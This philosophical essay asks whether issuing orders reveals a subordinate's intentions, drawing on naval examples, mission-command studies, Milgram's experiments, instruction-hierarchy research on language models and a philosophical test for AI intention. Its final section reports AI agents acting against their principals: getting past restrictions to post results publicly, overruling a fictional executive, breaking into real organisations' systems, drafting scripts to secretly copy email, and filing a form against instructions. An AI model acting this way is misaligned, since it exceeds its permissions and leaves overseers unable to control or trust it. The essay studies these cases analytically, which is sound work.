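On the propositional view, the captain and Ann can intend exactly the same thing, but that isn't enough for the captain to know what Ann intends. Suppose Ann accepts the order and Ben refuses it. The captain intends Clean(Ann) and Clean(Ben), and she can know both of her own intentions equally well. But she can't tell from their contents that Ann shares hers and Ben doesn't. Similarly, two people can believe the same proposition, but the captain can't find out whether Ben believes it will rain just by noticing that she believes it herself.

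The captain is in the same position on the act view. "To clean the floor" is neither true nor false, but "Ann intends to clean the floor" is true and "Ben intends to clean the floor" is false. We can write these as Intends(Ann, Clean) and Intends(Ben, Clean). The captain knows from her order that Clean goes in the second place, but not whether either statement is true.

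## What an order leaves open: means, motives and refusal

Suppose the captain has ordered a sailor called Dunn to clean the main cabin's floor by six o'clock, and she knows he has accepted the order. She therefore knows that he intends to clean the floor, but she may know very little about what else he intends or why.

Anscombe held that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. Suppose Dunn scrubs the cabin floor without noticing that a surveyor has chalked measurements on it. He rubs them out, but he doesn't intend to. The captain may foresee this, as the officer who ordered the bombing raid could foresee the civilian deaths, but she didn't order it. She can learn from Dunn's acceptance only that he intends the act her order described, or the act he took it to describe.

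### The same order, obeyed in different ways

The captain didn't say how to clean the floor. Dunn might use a mop, or sand and a scrubbing stone, or he might pay the cabin boy to do it. At noon he may not have thought about this yet, in which case he has no intention about the means for anyone to know.

Dunn may have a further purpose. Two passengers in the next cabin are quarrelling over a will, and he wants to scrub near the wall so that he can listen. He does intend to clean the floor, because he needs to be seen cleaning it. But if the passengers go up on deck, he may lose interest in cleaning, and the captain would not have expected that.

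Motives are different again, because a motive need not be something the subordinate is trying to achieve. One sailor may clean the floor out of loyalty and another because he fears a flogging. The captain gets the same clean floor from both, but if she announces that she is giving up flogging, the second sailor may stop cleaning.

Dunn's intention may also have a condition that he hasn't mentioned, such as "unless it gets dangerous". Almost every intention has conditions like this. If the ship catches fire, he will put down the mop, and the captain would want him to, but she would object if the condition were "unless it takes more than an hour". Dunn may never have thought of such a condition, so he might not have been able to tell her about it at noon. He knows without observation that he means to eavesdrop, but he may not learn how much danger he will put up with until the sea gets rough.

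Finally, he may obey the order in a way meant to defeat its point. The captain wants the floor clean because an inspector is coming aboard at six. Dunn dislikes the captain, so he scrubs it at five to six and leaves it wet, hoping the inspector will slip. An honest sailor who knew nothing about the inspector might have done the same. The captain can't tell the two sailors apart by knowing what she ordered or by looking at the wet floor.

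In each case, Dunn intends to clean the floor by six, and each would count as a success in the captain's record of 200 orders.

### Stating a purpose and leaving the means open

Commanders in war often can't see the fighting they direct, so armies have had to decide how much an order should leave open. In a 1907 article translated in Tactical Notebook's *Commander's Intent*, Clemens Spohn compares two orders a regimental commander might give on meeting the enemy. The first is "The advance guard will delay the enemy." The second tells the advance guard to occupy Hill X and fight from there. The commander thinks the hill is 1,000 metres from the enemy. If it is actually 1,500 metres away, the advance guard can't fire without wasting ammunition. If it is within effective rifle range, the advance guard will have to attack or retreat, and Spohn thinks either would destroy it. The officer in charge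 would then have to ignore the order.

If the subordinate accepts the second order, the regimental commander knows more about what he intends at that moment, including where he means to put his men. But that intention won't last if the hill is in the wrong place. If he accepts the first order, she knows what he is trying to achieve but not how, and what she knows is more likely to stay true.

Many Western armies now call the first approach mission command. Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command*, explains that it involves giving subordinates as little explicit instruction as possible, so that they can exploit opportunities without waiting for new orders. They get a statement of "commander's intent" instead, which mainly covers the commander's objectives and the result she wants. Carol McCann and Ross Pigeau, two Canadian defence researchers, describe commander's intent as a bounded set of acceptable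 solutions. A commander who works this way chooses to leave some of her subordinates' intentions up to them, so she cannot know those intentions from her order.

Mission command also changes what a refusal means. The Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke wanted subordinates to understand the purpose of an order so that they could pursue it even when they had to act differently than ordered. Stewart repeats a story in which a major, who had made a tactical error by following his superior's directions, told Prince Frederick Charles that he had learned to treat such an order as if the king had given it. The prince replied that the king had made him a major in the belief that he would know when not to obey. An officer who abandons Hill X so that he can keep delaying the enemy disobeys the words of his order but shares its purpose, while Dunn, with his wet floor, obeys the words without sharing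 the purpose.

Officers may also differ over which part of an order they are accepting. Stewart reports a survey in which A. D. Firth asked 30 British and 30 American army officers what mattered most to them: the task they had been given, its purpose or the higher commander's intent. Over 80% of the British officers chose the commander's intent and none chose the task. Among the Americans, 40% chose the intent, and the rest divided about equally between task and purpose. The samples are small, and Stewart calls his own reading of them speculative. But if the difference is real, two officers could sincerely accept the same order and intend different things.

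Samuels (2014), in *Friction, Chaos and Order(s)*, uses Stephen Bungay's term "alignment gap" for the difference between what commanders want units to do and what the units do. He distinguishes this from a knowledge gap, which is the difference between what commanders would like to know about the local situation and what they do know. He also distinguishes it from an effects gap, which occurs when units act as planned but get an unexpected result. Commanders can try to close the alignment gap by stating their general intent and relying on initiative, or by making subordinates follow detailed orders exactly.

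Samuels gets eight approaches to command by combining this choice with two others: whether the commander knows more or less than her subordinates about the local situation, and whether she intervenes when things go wrong. In mission command, the commander knows less, relies on her subordinates' initiative and does not intervene. Samuels suspects that modern Western armies may really practise what he calls detached control, in which the commander also knows less and does not intervene, but issues definitive orders and leaves her subordinates to struggle with them.

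The alignment gap concerns what units do, so it can exist even when nobody disobeys. Samuels quotes Clausewitz's remark that a battalion consists of individuals, the least important of whom may delay things or make them go wrong. A battalion may be late even though its members intend exactly what their commander wants.

### Company commanders and their battalion commanders' intent

Mission command works only if subordinates can judge what their commander would want when the plan no longer fits. *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000), a chapter of *The Human in Command*, reports a test of whether they can. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, described the study again for military readers the same year in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, which adds some details about the units.

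The commander and four company commanders from each of four active-duty US Army battalions took part. The battalion commanders received a brigade order to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack. They and their staffs had a week to write their own orders, including statements of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write their orders and brief them back to their battalion commanders.

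An investigator next invented two developments for each battalion. In one, a company could no longer complete its mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's ultimate aim. In the other, it had succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said how they expected each company commander to respond. The company commanders thought aloud on video about what they would do, and the battalion commanders watched the tapes and judged whether the responses matched their intent.

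Sixteen company commanders each faced two developments, making 32 episodes. The battalion commanders found a match in 17 of them (53%), but Shattuck and Woods discounted six of these. In three, the company commander had decided to stay where he was only because he had misunderstood the information he had. In the other three, the company commander's decision differed substantially from that of the battalion commander, who had accepted it because his subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches out of 32, or 34%.

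In the first three of the six discounted episodes, the battalion commander was right about what his subordinate would decide, but only by luck. In the other three, he was wrong about the decision but had some reason to think that his subordinate shared his aims. The 34% figure counts only episodes in which both the decision and the aims matched. If only the decision has to match, the figure rises to 14 out of 32, or 44%. It is also 44% if we instead count every episode in which the battalion commander approved of his subordinate's thinking and that thinking was not based on a misunderstanding.

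Stewart objects that the study seems to have tested whether company commanders found the battalion commander's own solution, when it should have tested whether they stayed within the bounds of his intent. Some of the 15 responses that didn't match might have passed that test. This is a fair criticism of the study as a measure of how well the officers communicated. But the battalion commanders still predicted those 15 decisions wrongly, so the objection doesn't support the view that a commander can tell from his order what his subordinates will decide.

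Some of the failures resemble literal compliance, but without the malice. When something unexpected happened on a neighbouring part of the battlefield, some company commanders kept to their assigned mission even though this endangered the larger aim. Unlike successful commanders, unsuccessful ones generally didn't refer to the statement of intent. Shattuck also found that battalion and company commanders sometimes disagreed about the meaning of military terms, such as "delay". Spohn's model order depends on that word, so two such officers could both accept the order and intend different things.

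The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did not seem to do better. This is surprising if commanders learn what their subordinates intend through long acquaintance, but sixteen officers are too few to settle the question.

Shattuck and Woods measured decisions that officers said they would make in an imagined situation. The officers did not have to carry out those decisions, and none refused an order. The new developments also raised questions that the original orders had left open, so a company commander's answer may have been a new decision rather than an intention he already had. The results therefore show that accepting an order settles little about what a subordinate will decide later, but not that a battalion commander was wrong about what his officers intended when they briefed their plans back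 to him.

They also don't show whether giving the orders improved the officers' forecasts. Former battalion commanders watched the tapes and commented on them as neutral observers. If some of them had read the orders and made forecasts beforehand, we could compare their forecasts with those of the officers who had given the orders.

### Milgram's participants

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962 can be seen as a search for the hidden conditions people place on their obedience. An experimenter asked each participant to act as a "teacher" and give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram (1981) wrote that the purpose was to see how far a person would go before refusing.

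In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 versions of Milgram's experiment. They left out two others in which going to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% went to 450 volts, though the rate varied greatly among the main versions.

| Version | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switches while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
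| Learner in another room, no cries | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner in another room, cries out (baseline) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner in another room, cries out and mentions heart trouble; held in a shabby office in Bridgeport | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
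| Experimenter leaves a phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Predicting how a participant would respond required knowing much more than the experimenter's orders. Psychiatrists who read a description of the baseline version expected almost nobody to reach the end, but Haslam and colleagues put the actual rate at 500 times the psychiatrists' estimate. The versions without an experimenter in the room most resemble the captain giving orders over her speakerphone. Far fewer people obeyed in those versions than in the baseline, so a captain who had only given orders face to face could easily overestimate how many sailors would obey her over a speakerphone.

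When participants chose the level themselves, only one of 40 used the strongest shock. This suggests that most of those who went that far in the baseline did so because the experimenter told them to, not because they wanted to hurt someone. But this group result doesn't show why any particular person continued.

Participants' own explanations are more direct. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports what Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz found when they listened to 91 interviews that followed the experiments. Of the 46 people who had gone to the maximum, 72% said at least once that the learner had not really been harmed. Just under 60% said they had been following instructions, and around 10% mentioned fulfilling a contract. People gave more than one reason, and they had just done something that called for an excuse, so these answers can't simply be taken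 as their motives.

What participants intended depends on whether they believed the shocks were real. Someone who presses the last switch thinking the machine is fake intends to press a switch, and perhaps to play along, but not to shock anyone. On Milgram's measure, he is still as obedient as someone who does intend to. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, analysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who didn't.

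In Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris reject the idea that disbelief explains the obedience. They reply that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the set-up, and that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. They also point to how distressed many participants were, which is good evidence that many were not just playing along. But Milgram asked about belief after telling participants that the shocks were fake, when obedient participants had a reason to say they had suspected it and proud ones had a reason to deny having been fooled. The two analyses may also be compatible, since most participants could have believed in the shocks while those with doubts went somewhat further. Someone could also believe that the shocks were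 painful and still think, as most of the obedient interviewees said, that they did no real harm.

Other participants complied in ways that defeated the supposed purpose of the exercise, which the experimenter had presented as a study of memory. According to PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026), Kaposi and Sumeghy found that obedient participants skipped steps and talked over the learner's protests, which made the memory test meaningless, and that the experimenter rarely corrected them. Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the participants were not being violent for the sake of an orderly memory study. That may be true of many of them, but the tapes record only what people did. A frightened person who rushes through the questions to end the session can sound like someone who no longer cares about the study.

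Milgram measured behaviour, and his count of who reached 450 volts may mislead us about intentions, even among participants who believed everything they were told. The experimenter asked for one more shock at a time, so a participant could reach the last switch by repeatedly deciding to press just one more, without ever having intended to go that far. Another might already have decided to stop at the next switch, but he would have looked obedient to the experimenter until he did. Refusal is more revealing because it shows that the participant no longer intends to continue, but it doesn't show whether he stopped because he pitied the learner, feared being sued or saw the two teachers beside him stop first.

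### What the captain could have added

The captain could also have ordered Dunn to scrub the floor with sand, finish by five so that it would dry, and remember that the inspector must find it safe to walk on. If he accepts all of this, she has the same reason to think he intends these things as to think he intends to clean the floor. An order can pass on means, deadlines and purposes because a person can adopt them as his own aims. But the more means she specifies, the more likely one of them will turn out to be like Hill X.

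Other parts of his intention are harder to determine by ordering. She can tell him to clean the floor whatever the weather, but even if he sincerely agrees, neither of them may know whether he will carry on in a gale until there is one. She can't make him clean it out of loyalty by telling him to, because he can't simply decide to be loyal. However carefully she words the order, Dunn can accept all of it and still choose to start with the boards beside the passengers' wall. To find that out, she would have to ask him, watch him or know him well.

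## Whether instructing an AI system reveals what it intends

Dunn could hide his eavesdropping behind an order because he already had interests of his own when he received it. A newly started AI system seems to have none, so perhaps whoever instructs it can know everything it intends. Suppose the captain uses an AI agent to buy the ship's stores and types "Order white paint for the main cabin by Friday". The agent runs on a language model, a program trained by its developer first to predict text and then to give helpful answers. It counts as an agent because it can also use tools, such as a web browser and the ship's account with a supplier.

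### Whether there is an intention to know

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI agent can intend to buy paint, whereas nobody doubted that Cole could intend to clean a cabin. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine two traditions on which an AI agent might have intentions. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if these states best explain its complex behavior, whatever is going on inside it. Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining a system the intentional stance, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that he applies it to animals and machines as well as people. Agents that write software fit this view well. They split a large job into parts, write a plan, test the results and try something else when a step fails, and it is hard to explain this without mentioning what they are trying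 to do.

Other philosophers reach similar conclusions about desire. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines desires as representations of a state to be achieved, and finds good reasons to think that many AI systems have them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that almost all of the range of theories it considers suggest that agents built on language models can have beliefs and desires. Intending to do something also involves being set on doing it, but an agent that makes a plan and works through it seems to come close.

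The main difficulty for interpretationists is that small changes in wording can make a language model behave very differently, which makes it hard to say that it has any stable goal. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each session might produce a new agent with its own goals, so that the one playing chess today has no interest in the poetry another wrote yesterday. Or the varied behaviour might all serve one underlying goal, such as pleasing the user. If each session produces a new agent, the one the captain instructs may really want to get her some paint. If the agent only wants to please her, it is more like a sailor who cleans to win favour and might be content if the cabin only looks clean.

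Representationalists require an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Separate programs could then use the model's internal activity to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. This is good evidence that the model represented the board, but a system can represent a board without intending to win. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that internal representations, and not only memorisation and lookup, drive what language models do, and says that this matters for whether the models have intentions.

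A third position is that language models have no intentions of the relevant kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a speaker's intention has to settle whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and that language models have no such intentions. They say that if these models have any implicit intentions, these are to predict the next piece of text. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) also gives reasons to doubt that chatbots intend to communicate, but denies that this makes their output meaningless.

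These arguments are about intentions to communicate. A cat can be set on catching a mouse without meaning anything by a word, so an agent that means nothing by "paint" might still be set on getting some. The claim that a model could aim only at the next piece of text is a more serious objection to this, because it would rule out aiming at paint too. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text about it, so a model's training task doesn't settle what it represents. Still, if the agent has no intention to communicate, the captain can't take its word as she took Ames's. Its reply "I'll order the paint today" may be good evidence that the paint will come, but it would not pass on a speaker's knowledge of what he intends.

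### A definition that can be tested

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, try to avoid this dispute by defining intention in a way that behaviour can test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if a different action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. But he would still want to start the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

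Formally, let π be the agent's policy, meaning the way it chooses what to do, and let π′ be another policy it could have followed. Let U be the utility the agent gets, a number measuring how well things go by its own lights. The agent intentionally causes a set of outcomes Y by following π if, for some π′,

E(U, following π) ≤ E(U, following π′ with Y guaranteed),

where E stands for the expected value, and no smaller set of outcomes would do.

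Suppose the captain's agent gets 10 points if the paint arrives and loses 1 for the effort of ordering it. Ordering the paint earns it 9 points, and doing nothing earns it 0. If the paint were guaranteed to arrive anyway, doing nothing would earn 10, which is at least as good as ordering, so the agent intends the paint to arrive. Ordering the paint also gives the supplier a profit, but if only the profit were guaranteed, doing nothing would still earn 0. Guaranteeing both would raise that to 10, but guaranteeing the paint alone is enough, so the profit doesn't count as intended. The full definition also identifies the circumstances in which the agent intends the outcome. For example, a video service that wants people to keep watching doesn't intentionally keep someone watching who has fallen asleep with the app on.

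Ward and colleagues define the intention *with which* an agent acts, which differs from an intention to do something later. Dunn, for example, intends to clean the floor, but he would still want to be near the passengers' wall if the floor were going to be clean anyway. By this definition, the clean floor is not one of the outcomes he intends. So if the captain could apply this test to a subordinate, she would learn about his purpose, which his acceptance of her order does not reveal.

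In practice, nobody can observe an agent's utility directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent does what is best for it in all circumstances and switches policy only when it gains by doing so. They tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, a 2023 model since surpassed by later ones. When they told it to get a user to say "banana" once, it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but carried on if the user said "apple". By their test, it intended to make the user say "banana" but did not intend to make the user say "apple".

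The test can also give wrong results. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but when the user added that he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was until the user mentioned the explosive, or that the mention changed the balance between being helpful and harmless. They also accept that it is unclear how far language models meet the assumptions behind their proof.

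The captain has to watch what the agent does to use this test, so it doesn't let her know what the agent intends without observation. But the test is much easier to use on an AI agent than on a sailor. She can't go back to noon and give Dunn the same order with the floor already clean, but she could restart her purchasing agent with the same instruction and a locker full of white paint.

### One agent, several commanders

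The captain may not be the only one instructing the agent. Suppose the company that owns the ship has told the agent never to spend more than £200 without approval, and the agent reads "Every order of paint must include a tin of primer" on the supplier's website. All three instructions reach the model as text, so developers have to train it to rank them. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses a ranking that earlier researchers proposed, in which instructions from whoever sets up the system come first, then the user's, then any the agent finds in the output of a tool, such as a web page. The company's instructions, called system instructions, therefore outrank the captain's.

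*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) says that when system and user instructions conflict, a model should reject only the conflicting parts of the user's request and still help with the rest. Suppose a captain tells an agent to buy white paint today, but the company's instruction requires approval for the £300 purchase. The agent should find a supplier and ask for approval before buying the paint. The captain might never have seen the company's instruction. If she believes the agent intends to buy the paint today, she is wrong, even though her instruction was clear and the agent is working properly. A captain whose sailor had sealed orders from an admiral could make the same mistake.

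This also limits what each commander can know. The company knows its own instruction but not what the captain will ask for, and the captain may know only her own. Someone who knew all the instructions and their ranking could work out what the agent ought to do, but to know what it intends, they would also have to know whether it follows the ranking.

### Whether the agent has only the intentions it receives

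On the intention-giving view, a subordinate adopts what the commander has decided without deciding it again. An AI agent may seem to fit this view better than a sailor does. A sailor who hears an order already has plans, friends among the crew and opinions about the captain. Goldstein and Levinstein say that an agent gets its objectives from the user's prompt, not from itself, and that current agents start each session without memories of earlier ones. An agent told to buy paint therefore has no earlier plan that could conflict with the order. Its developer has also trained it to follow instructions, so it is ready to obey before the captain types anything. If it intends to buy paint, it is hard to see where the intention could have come from except the captain.

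This is a good reason to expect the agent's task to match the captain's instruction. But Goldstein and Levinstein mention the same fact as a reason to doubt that agents have desires of their own, because the desires we attribute to them depend on their instructions. If the agent's apparent desires came entirely from the instruction, the captain might be right about what it would do, but it would be less clear that the agent had a mind for her to know about.

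The usual reply is that the instruction is not the only source of an AI system's behaviour. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, an agent's behaviour comes from its original training on text, later training, system instructions and what the user says, and no clear hierarchy of goals unites these. They report Raphaël Millière's argument that the later training produces shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt and does not make models weigh up norms. Ward and colleagues found a simple example of a trained tendency. When a user said he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it advised him to take the aspirin. By their test, GPT-4 intended to get him medical help, although nothing in the conversation had instructed it to.

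Sailors also have dispositions that no order mentions, but a captain who grew up among people can guess many of them. She can guess, for example, that sailors will stop mopping if the ship catches fire. She can guess much less about a model that someone else trained, and its developer can't list every disposition that the training produced.

The reply is therefore right that the agent has more than one source of goals, but part of the original argument still stands. The captain's instruction may fix what the agent is working on, while its training affects how it does the work, what else it tries to achieve and when it stops. The same was true of Dunn, except that even the agent's obedience depends on its training. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* describes how developers can teach a model to obey the right commander. Another model rewrites half of the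 users' requests so that they conflict with the system instructions, and the model in training earns rewards for working out which should prevail. The captain's instruction has its effect only because someone has already trained the agent in this kind of way and the training succeeded.

### Tests with conflicting instructions

Researchers can check whether instructing a model worked by giving it conflicting instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes following a single instruction from choosing which of two should prevail. A model could be good at the first and bad at the second, just as a sailor might scrub the deck perfectly because a passenger told him to, when the captain had ordered him to do something else.

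*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models with conflicting system and user instructions. The instructions concerned formatting, wording and style, so a program could check which one each model had followed. Some models favoured the system instruction, some favoured the user's, and some were unaffected by which channel an instruction came through. Within one model family, larger models gave more weight to the system channel.

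The researchers also examined the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024 that usually followed the user. They could use a simple calculation on that activity to predict which instruction the model would follow. When they altered the activity directly, the model followed the system instruction 53% of the time, up from 13.2%. They tried this on only one model and four conflicts.

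The rise to 53% suggests that Llama often failed to follow the system instruction even though it was able to. If we are willing to attribute intentions to it, it often intended something other than what the instruction called for. The reason is less clear. It might have treated the user as the higher authority, or not distinguished between the user and the system at all. The person who wrote the system instruction could not have known this just from writing it. A researcher who examined the model's internal activity could have known which instruction it would follow, but that is a kind of observation.

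The benchmark in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* helps separate disobedience from lack of skill. It contains 78,894 test items in six languages. In one condition, the model gets only the higher-ranking instruction; in the other, a lower-ranking instruction contradicts it. In a hypothetical case, a model follows the higher-ranking instruction 95 times out of 100 when it appears alone and 60 times out of 100 when it is contradicted. Lack of skill would account for about 5 of the 40 failures in the second condition, and the contradictory instruction for the other 35. Those 35 could still reflect either a misunderstanding about rank or a disposition to please the user.

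*Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) varies how forcefully the system and the user word their instructions. It also counts refusals, and attempts to satisfy both sides, separately from obedience to one side. A model that tries to satisfy both has not ignored either, though its response may satisfy neither.

*IF-RewardBench* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of misunderstanding. It tests judge models, language models that grade other models' answers. When system and user instructions conflicted, the judges tended to prefer answers that followed the user and violated the system instruction. On items drawn from an earlier set of short conversations with frequent conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. Because a judge does not have to carry out either instruction, these errors show that it misread which one had priority, not that it was set on obeying the user. If a developer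 used such a judge to train an agent, the judge's misunderstanding could become the agent's disposition to follow the user over the system instruction.

### Agents that did something else

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from actual use. A model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, with instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's rules required participants to submit their results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model did that instead, after spending an hour finding a way past restrictions that should have stopped it. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

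Lack of skill does not explain this, since earlier models had given up on submitting because they could not get past the restrictions. The model might have misunderstood, treating the contest's rules as part of its task because it was supposed to work on the contest. It might also have forgotten the restriction, since OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped. But even if the model misunderstood or forgot at first, by the end it was persistently working to get its results onto GitHub. On most views that allow AI systems to have intentions, it intended something different from what its instructions called for. Whoever instructed it would have been right that it intended to improve on the contest's results, but wrong that it intended to keep its own results on Slack.

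In a simulation that Anthropic published in July 2026, its model Claude overruled a fictional version of the company's chief executive (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026). The lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, worried about this even if the model's motives were ethical. It looks more like a difference of intention than a misunderstanding, because an agent has to take account of a decision in order to overrule it. But a model that treats a scenario as fiction may not behave as it would in a real company.

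Anthropic's models also made the opposite kind of mistake. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic gave them a fictional security exercise, and in three incidents they broke into the systems of real organisations. If they believed those organisations were part of the exercise, they were doing what they thought they had been told to do, and the break-ins resulted from a misunderstanding. Ward and colleagues discuss a similar case. Louis is on his way to kill his uncle when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because intentions depend on beliefs about the situation. If the models had signs that the organisations were real and carried on anyway, the misunderstanding would be a much weaker excuse.

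Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that on 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed a more recent case, in which one of its agents wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. The agent wrote them after its context, the text it was working from, had been reset. OpenAI thinks the behaviour might come from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but is uncertain. If so, training for one purpose produced a disposition that nobody wanted and no instruction mentioned. It is hard to say whether the agent intended to copy the email, because people also draft things they haven't decided to use.

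When an AI agent departs from its instructions, outsiders often can't tell why. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* that Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had submitted a federal form against instructions. The agents could have misread the instruction, forgotten it or deliberately disobeyed it, and the submission alone doesn't show which. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, Manifold Security reviewed 59 incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12% gave the exact model and version.

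Counting incidents does not help much either. Mint's *Why is AI doing its own thing?* cites a British research centre that has recorded more than 1,600 reports in 2026 of AI systems ignoring instructions or otherwise acting against what users wanted. The captain could calculate that she was right about her sailors' intentions 98% of the time because she knew she had given 200 orders. Nobody knows how many instructions users gave AI systems in total, so she can't use the 1,600 reports to work out how likely her agent is to intend what she typed.
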